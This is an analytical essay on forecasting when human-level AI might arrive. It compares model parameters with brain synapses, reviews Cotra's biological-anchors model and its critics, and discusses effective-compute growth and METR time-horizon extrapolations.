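The Chinchilla rule doesn't show how much data a model would need if it learned as well as a person does. For r = 1, the rule gives 2 × 10^15 tokens, which is more than Patel thinks any frontier model uses.

Suppose instead that the model learns from 10^11 tokens, which is within Patel's range for everything a person's senses take in. This is a high figure if we count only words. Cotra calculates that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens equal about 100 lifetimes of reading, so 32 years of nonstop reading would come to about 3 billion tokens.

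| Training data | Compute if r = 0.01 | Compute if r = 1 | Compute if r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^34 |
| 10^14 tokens, as in a large current model | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 10^11 tokens, as for a person with all senses | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2 × 10^8 tokens, as for a person's words alone | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

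With an r of 1, moving from the first row to the third cuts the compute 20,000-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, r would have to fall by a factor of about 140 to give the same reduction. The choice of data can therefore affect the compute more than anything researchers have measured about synapses.

On the third row, GPT-6 Astra's compute would be enough for any r up to about 15. The obstacle would be that no known method trains a network to human level on so little data, and growth in compute is little help in predicting when someone will find one.

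Even with such a method, the compute might be higher than the figure in the third row, because 6ND counts a token each time the model trains on it. With 960 passes over the data, as in the experiment by Mandal and colleagues, training a model with 10^14 parameters on 10^11 tokens would take 5.8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 60 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

### From training compute to a year

Developers buy more and better chips, and they find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combined the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If software has become ten times as efficient since 2020, one operation today counts as ten operations in 2020.

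Effective compute takes log F / log g years to grow by a factor of F, where g is its yearly growth factor. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log 3.6, or 3.6 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the same increase takes 1.9 years.

Both rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson expected the lower rate. The higher one is Epoch AI's figure, which multiplies 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by a threefold gain from algorithms. The lower rate happens to be 3.6-fold too, so it is also roughly how fast effective compute would grow if algorithms stopped improving and physical compute kept growing at its recent pace.

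Recent evidence supports the figure for physical compute. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as training GPT-3 a little over six years earlier, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Spending on compute has grown at a similar pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives a rate of threefold a year for OpenAI, though the spending totals include compute for serving customers and running experiments.

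Growth in physical compute may slow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have been able to grow by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that once the top companies hold most of the total, they can grow only about as fast as the world adds chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. If physical compute only doubled each year while algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would take 2.6 years to grow a hundredfold.

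The figure for algorithmic progress is less certain. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. Epoch AI's figures imply a share of about 46% on a logarithmic scale. If the true share is 60% and the rest comes entirely from compute growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithms improve almost sevenfold a year.

Rates like this are also unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

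The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's compute in late 2026. In each range, the shorter time applies if compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and the longer one if it grows 3.6-fold.

| r | 20 tokens per parameter | 10^14 tokens | 10^11 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | already reached | already reached | already reached |
| 1 | 3.0 to 5.6 years | 1.8 to 3.2 years | already reached |
| 100 | 6.9 to 12.8 years | 3.7 to 6.8 years | 0.8 to 1.4 years |

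Under the Chinchilla rule, an r of 1 gives a date between late 2029 and mid-2032, and an r of 100 gives one between about 2033 and 2039. By these dates, a single training run could be large enough, but developers would still need suitable data, working methods and a reason to spend the money.

### Counting better algorithms twice

Better algorithms can lower r, because they let a model do more with the same number of parameters. If r comes from comparing the brain with a 2026 model, it already reflects improvements in algorithms up to 2026.

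An r based on 2026 models should be paired with 2026 physical compute, as in the table above, and only later algorithmic improvements should count as extra. Suppose a forecaster judges from recent models that r is 0.01, which makes the requirement 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecaster then multiplies GPT-6 Astra's compute by 1,000, for six years of algorithmic progress since GPT-3, and concludes that developers passed the requirement almost 8,000-fold. This counts that progress twice, because it is already one reason the estimate of r is 0.01.

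Forecasts can contain the same mistake. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenfold fall in r cuts the compute needed a hundredfold, which equals 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Someone who expects better methods to lower r tenfold by 2031, and also adds the full yearly gain from algorithms, counts some of the same progress twice.

The choice of data can also cause double counting. MIT FutureTech, a lab that studies trends in computing, tested where a decade of efficiency gains in training language models came from. At a training compute of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 91% of the total came from two changes. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was the Chinchilla rule, which led developers to train smaller models on more data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter,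 so a forecaster who assumes 20 has already included the second change.

MIT FutureTech also found that both gains grow with the amount of compute. Improvements that helped models of every size gave less than a tenfold gain in total. The two growth rates, 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms, are therefore probably not independent. If developers stopped building larger data centres, much of the measured progress in algorithms might slow too.

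### Cotra's estimate of the model

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when developers could afford to train a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020, using several quantities from biology as anchors, and then estimated when someone could pay for it.

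Cotra started from the brain's computation rather than its number of synapses. She took 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as Carlsmith's median, and raised it to 10^16 because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. She thought a model working at human speed would need to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how fast people speak, read and react, and by how often synapses receive spikes.

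Each parameter would then account for between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second, which allows from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to prefer fewer parameters, since smaller models need less data. She divided the FLOP per second by about 30, which gives a central estimate of 3 × 10^14 parameters.

Cotra's estimate implies that r, the number of parameters per synapse, is 3 if the brain has 10^14 synapses and 0.3 if it has 10^15. Cotra thus arrived at roughly one parameter per synapse without assuming it. But this is weaker evidence for that ratio than it looks, because Carlsmith's estimate is itself based on the number of synapses. Multiplying his median of 1 to 10 FLOP per second per synapse by ten and dividing by 30 gives an r between 0.3 and 3. That result depends entirely on how much computation one attributes to a spike and how often a model uses its parameters.

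In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's model as ten times the size of a human brain, but the factor of ten applies to operations per second. By number of parameters, the model is about the size of a brain.

### How long before the model learns from a mistake

To get from the size of the model to its training compute, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8.

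Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to handle as much material as a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^0.8, where K is a constant estimated from experiments and 0.8 is Cotra's central value for the exponent.

H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience is needed to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets a correction after every token, but when a model is learning to run a company, the results of a decision might not be clear for months, and each lesson would take millions of seconds of computation.

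Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and divided that range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. The resulting medians for training compute are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the simple calculation from r (120N²) gives 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, almost the same as Cotra's short-horizon estimate. Going from her short horizon to her long one multiplies the compute by ten million. Under the Chinchilla rule, r would have to rise more than 3,000-fold to have the same effect. Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty.

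### What each anchor assumes about synapses

Cotra combined the three horizons with three other anchors, weighting each by her probability that it describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough.

| Anchor | Assumption about synapses | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | no fixed number of parameters | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | r of 0.3 to 3 | 10^31 | 20% |
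| Neural network, medium horizon | r of 0.3 to 3 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | r of 0.3 to 3 | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | r below 0.00001 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | no fixed number of parameters | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | none given | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the operations a brain performs in 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10^27, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, since they hadn't produced a transformative model, and this raised the median to 10^28.

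Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. A model with only 10^11 or 10^12 parameters might be enough, which means an r of 0.01 or less. Or a model might have 10^15 parameters, an r of 1 to 10, and learn from far less data than current methods need. A low compute estimate is therefore compatible with either a low or a high r.

The genome anchor uses 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, that is more than 100,000 synapses per parameter. This anchor still requires 300 times as much compute as the short-horizon neural network, because it assumes that each training example takes years.

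Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a compact model, because it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. She also noted that a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. By the same reasoning, a mouse-sized model that could quickly learn new video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had made one.

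For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total number of operations in all animal brains since the first nerve cells. She assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 synapses, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP, calculated without any figure for human synapses.

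### From the anchors to 2050

According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and about 78% by 2100.

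At these combined rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, compared with 3.6-fold in the 2026 review. A tenfold change in r would then move the neural-network anchors by about five years. To bring those anchors forward by twenty years, r would have to fall almost 10,000-fold.

### Why the forecast came out late

By 2026, few people who expected current methods to reach human-level AI still thought it would take until the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 version of the model had already moved the median to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans. With the new numbers, the model gave 2030.

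Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate mainly to one input, algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the 3.6-fold annual growth they forecast and the actual 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute, but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

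Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on improving that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet test progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. But even Hernandez and Brown's rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, so her adjustment explains only part of the error. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

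A commenter suggested that what sounded respectable in 2020 had partly settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that she had almost no other study to choose from. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Another reader said on Astral Codex Ten that they had put their own values into the original model and got a date of about 2030. The model therefore allowed early dates, but this doesn't show why Cotra chose her values.

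If algorithms have improved threefold a year since GPT-3, GPT-6 Astra's effective compute is roughly 10^30 FLOP, measured in 2020 operations. That is well above the lifetime anchor and a tenth of the short-horizon median. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon median in about a year and the medium-horizon median in 2031, close to Crox's date. Reaching the medium-horizon median would require a training run with about 270 times GPT-6 Astra's physical compute, so it depends on the data-centre boom lasting several more years.

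The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which comes to about 18 years at Cotra's growth rate and still almost seven at Epoch AI's. Alexander therefore goes too far when he thinks the choice of horizon hardly matters next to exponential growth because the model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude anyway.

He also rules out the short horizon because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, and human-level AI hasn't arrived. But the horizon in Cotra's formula is the amount of experience used for each correction in training, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. Models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and they can now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some evidence that long tasks don't require long-horizon training, which favours the shorter anchors.

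### A handicap with no date

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far AI designs fall short of the brain, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Dialysis machines are less efficient than kidneys, for example, while solar panels do better than leaves. She also compared the operations per watt of a V100 chip with those of the brain. These comparisons suggested that artificial designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, give or take one.

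Schneider-Joseph noted that most of the comparisons don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone making them in 2000 or 2040 would get nearly the same number. But Cotra treated the result as a description of 2020 algorithms and assumed they would improve from there.

The starting year determines how much improvement the forecast includes. If the handicap described the algorithms of 2012 rather than those of 2020, eight more years of progress at threefold a year would reduce the compute needed in 2020 about 6,600-fold. The comparisons with kidneys and leaves give no reason to choose one year over the other.

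In the end Cotra raised the brain's FLOP per second by only one order of magnitude. This also made the model ten times larger, so the training compute rose by about two orders of magnitude, which delays the date by about five years at her growth rates. For the lifetime anchor she used a factor of 1,000, citing the finding that human products usually take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as natural ones. The objection applies to both adjustments.

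An r measured by comparing a particular model with a particular piece of brain doesn't have this problem, because we know when the model was made. For example, Beren Millidge compared PaLM with the brain's language areas, so the result applies to the methods of 2022.

### Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

The starting point of the calculation is also uncertain, because most leading companies keep their training compute secret. Anthropic gave a rare figure in December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less compute. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and he attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms.

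The figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites McCandlish's clarification that it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement applies only to most of the models, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

Under the Chinchilla rule, 10^26 FLOP can train a dense model with about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That would match a brain with 10^14 synapses only if r were about 0.009. Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 could still be right, even if that model is below the limit. With 10^26 FLOP, a dense model of that size could be trained on just under 5 trillion tokens, but a mixture of experts that activates only a small share of its parameters could be trained on many times more.

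If estimates for other companies are also too high, and the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP instead of 9.4 × 10^26, each future date in the table of years becomes about one to two years later. But this assumes that the compute needed for human-level AI stays the same. If Anthropic reached the frontier with a tenth of the compute that outsiders had assumed, its methods get more out of each operation, and a forecast based on those methods should use a lower requirement.

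On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of how well the company's models predict text before reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He notes that this measure can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Forecasters could use such a record to follow progress without guessing how many parameters or operations produced it.

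McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much larger. Effective compute could then grow faster than 10.7-fold a year, and differences in r would change the date less. At 30-fold a year, a tenfold change in r would move the date by about 16 months under the Chinchilla rule, and by about eight months if the amount of data were fixed.

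## What models smaller than the brain show, and whether the ratio still matters

If frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, as Patel assumes, each has 5% as many parameters as the brain has synapses if the brain has 10^14 synapses, or 0.5% if it has 10^15. By late 2026, these models beat nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work. That suggests that a parameter does more than a synapse, unless the models do only a small part of what a brain does.

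### What the models do well

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October *Science* published a Microsoft study of an AI system that diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

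The most widely used measurements of software skill come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, measured by how long the task takes the expert rather than how long the model runs.

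In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

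Some of these successes depended as much on computation as on parameters. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did a combined 100 years or so of work. If each ran like the sparse 5-trillion-parameter model described earlier, together they performed about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 250 times Carlsmith's median for one brain. All the agents could use copies of the same parameters, so a parameter count alone greatly understates the resources used to produce the proof.

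### What people still do better

People keep learning on the job, while a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. This may be one reason models do worse in real workplaces than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

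Models also do worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Programs can need much more practice than people to play a game well. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and roughly 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year. EfficientZero V2 needs far less experience than AlphaStar, but it scored only about 100 points in the Atari game *Private Eye*, compared with about 70,000 for people.

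Networks can get closer to human data efficiency without being as large as the brain. A 2025 program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised only inside its own model of the game and did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data.

Driving is the clearest physical example. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, which would take one person 20,000 years at 10,000 miles a year. Waymo also trains its driving program on billions of simulated miles. Some of that experience goes toward making the cars safer than people and covering rare events, so the comparison exaggerates how slowly they learn. The network that steers a car also has to fit on the car's computer, which limits its size, so the comparison doesn't show whether these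 programs learn slowly because they are too small or because their learning method is worse.

### Two readings of the same models

The forum comment that put r between 0.01 and 0.1 was a reply to the post about bees. The commenter thought forecasters should start with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude in both directions, and moved towards a low r after seeing what models could do. If r is in that range and the brain has 10^14 synapses, a model would need only 1 to 10 trillion parameters to match it, so models are already about the right size.

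Someone replied that GPT-3 already did its own job at or beyond human level, but that human brains do other things too. On this reading, the success of language models tells us about r only for the part of the brain that does the same work. If f is the share of the brain's synapses in that part, a model with 5 trillion parameters gives

r = 5 × 10^12 / (f × 10^14) = 0.05 / f.

r is 0.1 if the model does the work of half the brain, and 1 if it does the work of only a twentieth. Beren Millidge's estimate that the main language areas make up about 6% of the cortex would put r close to 1. But people presumably use much more of the cortex when they do mathematics or diagnose a patient, so a value below 1 is more likely for these skills. That lower value would still not apply to the parts of the brain that control movement or turn a few experiences into a lasting skill.

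A forum discussion titled *The comparison should between GPT-3 and linguistic-cortex* shows how training complicates the comparison between models and brains. One participant argued, much as Gwern does, that the brain is like a much larger model trained on much less data, because a brain can easily have many synapses but has little time to learn. Another participant guessed that two passes through GPT-3 take a tenth as many operations as running the brain's language areas for 0.3 seconds, and produce a comparable amount of useful thought. If so, GPT-3 produced about ten times as much useful thought per operation, but only after training on far more text than any person could read.

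The two readings lead to different expectations about size. If r is well below 1 for the whole brain, models should be able to learn on the job and handle physical tasks without growing far beyond 10 trillion parameters. Larger models might still know more or learn faster, but human-level AI wouldn't require them. If today's models do only part of the brain's work, they may need many more parameters to do the rest. Or the rest may require a different way of learning, in which case larger models would know more but wouldn't learn any better from experience.

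Recent progress fits the first expectation for reasoning. If Patel is right about 5 trillion parameters, frontier models have less than tripled in size since GPT-4 but become much more capable. Li also found that newer models reasoned far better than older ones of the same size. So r for reasoning falls as training improves, rather than being a fixed property of synapses and parameters. There is much less evidence about learning on the job, since developers have mostly trained models to solve problems with checkable answers.

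### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, objected to any use of brain figures to predict AI timelines. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Brains run slow, imprecise parts in parallel, while chips do fast, precise arithmetic. He also saw no reason to treat the brain as especially efficient. By his figures, neurons are 500,000 times further from the physical limit of energy efficiency than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes a cell's main fuel.

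Yudkowsky thought Hans Moravec had already made this mistake. Even if Moravec was right about the brain's computing power, nobody knew that an equally powerful computer would produce human-level AI. Likewise, Cotra's estimates of model size and training data might describe a system nobody would ever build.

A colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy replied that the forecast gave a soft upper bound on the date of human-level AI. If training a brain-sized model would work, human-level AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to train one, and a cheaper method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had already questioned whether training such a model would work, suspecting that a brain-sized version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

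That guess now looks wrong. Today's language models still use the transformer design and have gone far beyond GPT-3. However, much of the later progress came not from enlarging GPT-3 but from reinforcement learning and from reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer.

If Scott Alexander is right that Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, her method could have worked with a better estimate of that progress. A critic answered on a forum that reasoning models are just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers got much of the improvement by letting models compute for longer when they answer. Someone else defended Cotra, saying that this longer computation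 gave about two years of progress almost for free but can't continue for long, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

The critic also explained that rough estimates work when the error in each number is limited. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so their product is usually off by less than a factor of five. But a single number with unlimited error makes the result useless. Comparisons with brain parts give values of r that span about five orders of magnitude, so estimates of training compute span about ten under the Chinchilla rule.

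Yudkowsky is therefore right that brain figures can't be used to predict a specific year. If r is about 1, the upper bound still counts against dates much later than the early 2030s, but only on the assumption that current methods will work at a large enough size.

Yudkowsky's own forecast is hard to judge because he didn't publish a date. Cotra's colleague read his essay as implying a median between 2025 and 2040. That now looks better than 2050, but a 15-year range is easy to satisfy.

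### One graphics card

Steven Byrnes also thinks the number of synapses is a poor guide. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train human-level AI, and he expects the same card to run it at human speed once someone finds the right algorithm. In his view, the brain uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and learns from those results, a form of reinforcement learning that existing programs don't match.

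One argument that so little hardware could be enough is that several synapses may act as a single connection. If a dendrite responds only when all ten synapses in a cluster receive a spike at once, a program could represent the cluster as one condition instead of storing ten separate weights. If ten neighbouring groups of neurons also work together on the same calculation, a hundred synapses might amount to one connection in the program. This picture is simplified, and neuroscientists dispute how separate such clusters are.

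Even a 1,000-fold reduction of this kind would only reduce 10^14 synapses to 100 billion connections. At 4 bits each, these would take up 50 gigabytes, but a popular gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes's estimate therefore requires a reduction of at least 2,000-fold, or a program that doesn't store connections one by one.

A hardware engineer gave a much higher estimate of 68 terabytes in an online discussion, assuming 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. That is the memory of about 960 Nvidia A100 chips. The engineer argued that a chip needs a separate copy of an algorithm for every part of the retina that uses it, but weight sharing avoids most of those copies. The engineer later accepted that human-level AI probably wouldn't need exactly that much memory.

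The disagreement matters less for the date than it seems. The engineer put the cost of those chips at $24 million, or perhaps $50 million for the whole machine, which large AI companies can easily afford. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm but wrong about the hardware by a factor of 1,000, companies already have enough chips to use it, so the date depends on when someone finds the algorithm. The amount of hardware needed affects who could build the system and whether governments could control it by watching large data centres.

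Training time could be a bigger obstacle for a single card. If it runs a mind at human speed, giving that mind 18 years of experience takes 18 years. A company with a data centre could give many copies different experiences at the same time, if it knew how to combine what they learned.

### Whether AI needs a new algorithm or a larger model

Others, by contrast, think current methods need larger models. One forum commenter expects human-level AI to arrive somewhere between ten trillion and a quadrillion (10^15) parameters. The commenter thinks data centres able to handle such models will be widely available in three to five years, between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would let the models learn useful skills even though they need so many examples.

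A model with a quadrillion parameters would have an r of 10 if the brain has 10^14 synapses, or 1 if it has 10^15. The schedule is realistic only for a mixture of experts. Training a dense model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 130,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A mixture of experts of the same size, with one parameter in fifty active and trained on 10^14 tokens, would take about 13 times that estimate.

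The same commenter expects this AI to learn deep new skills slowly, and therefore not to lead quickly to superintelligence. A separate breakthrough could change that at any time, and companies could scale it up within about a year, much as they did with reinforcement learning in 2025.

The writer Robin Sloan (2026), by contrast, expects in *The secret of lightness* that someone will fit a model as capable as today's best into about 30 billion parameters, using a design or training method nobody has thought of yet. Sloan responds to the objection that the brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses by saying that language models aren't brains, so their numbers should be different too. That is a good reason not to assume an r of 1, but it gives no reason to expect 30 billion parameters instead of 30 trillion. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to look up many facts, since it could store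 only 7.5 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

| Position | New learning method needed? | Size | What determines the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the bee post | no | 1 to 10 trillion parameters, if the brain has 10^14 synapses | training, since the size is already within reach |
| Scaling current methods | no | up to 10^15 parameters | new data centres, around 2029 to 2031 |
| Gwern's proposal | a new way of training | more than 10 trillion, possibly more than 100 trillion | whether an expensive experiment works |
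| Sloan, for a model as good as today's best | yes | 30 billion parameters | when someone has the idea |
| Byrnes | yes | one gaming card | when someone finds the algorithm |

The need for a new algorithm doesn't by itself make human-level AI distant. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing, and concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply it. Byrnes emphasizes that once someone does know, very little hardware might be enough. Both can be right, since the algorithm could take a long time to find and human-level AI could then arrive suddenly. A low r would make that arrival more abrupt but wouldn't indicate when it will happen.

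Patel's view is further evidence that learning efficiency doesn't by itself determine when superintelligence will arrive. He sees an enormous gap between people and models, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Such a gap need not delay AI much, because developers can give models far more data than any person gets.

### Forecasts from measured abilities

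Many recent forecasters extend trends in what models can do, without comparing models to the brain. They don't have to guess the amount of training data, the effective horizon length in Cotra's formula, or r, and they can check their predictions within months.

METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, much slower than the recent pace of 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours, models need about 6.2 more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. They would get there in autumn 2028 at the recent pace, after 22 months, or in mid-2030 at the older pace.

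Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported the same rate earlier in 2026 and said this suggested human-level AI was about three years away. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

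Errors in the human completion times make little difference to the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions, such as counting people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But at the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only about four months, compared with about two to four years for a tenfold error in r under the Chinchilla rule.

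The choice of tasks matters more. A 33-fold gap between METR's tasks and real work at OpenAI equals about 18 months of growth at the recent pace. The true delay may be longer, since Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-style estimates did. Similarly, Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other skills.

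The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's graph doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

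No one knows which time horizon counts as human-level, either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this uncertainty a huge weakness of their earlier forecasts and say that perhaps no finite horizon is long enough. Their model still uses effective compute, as Davidson's did, but they estimate the amount needed from measured abilities instead of synapses. In August they added another measure, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend to the level at which a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones.

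By November their forecasts had moved sharply. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate for AI, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

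This close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the extrapolations use the same METR estimate or rely on staff members' reports of their own productivity. The speed of the revision also shows how much such forecasts depend on the latest measurement.

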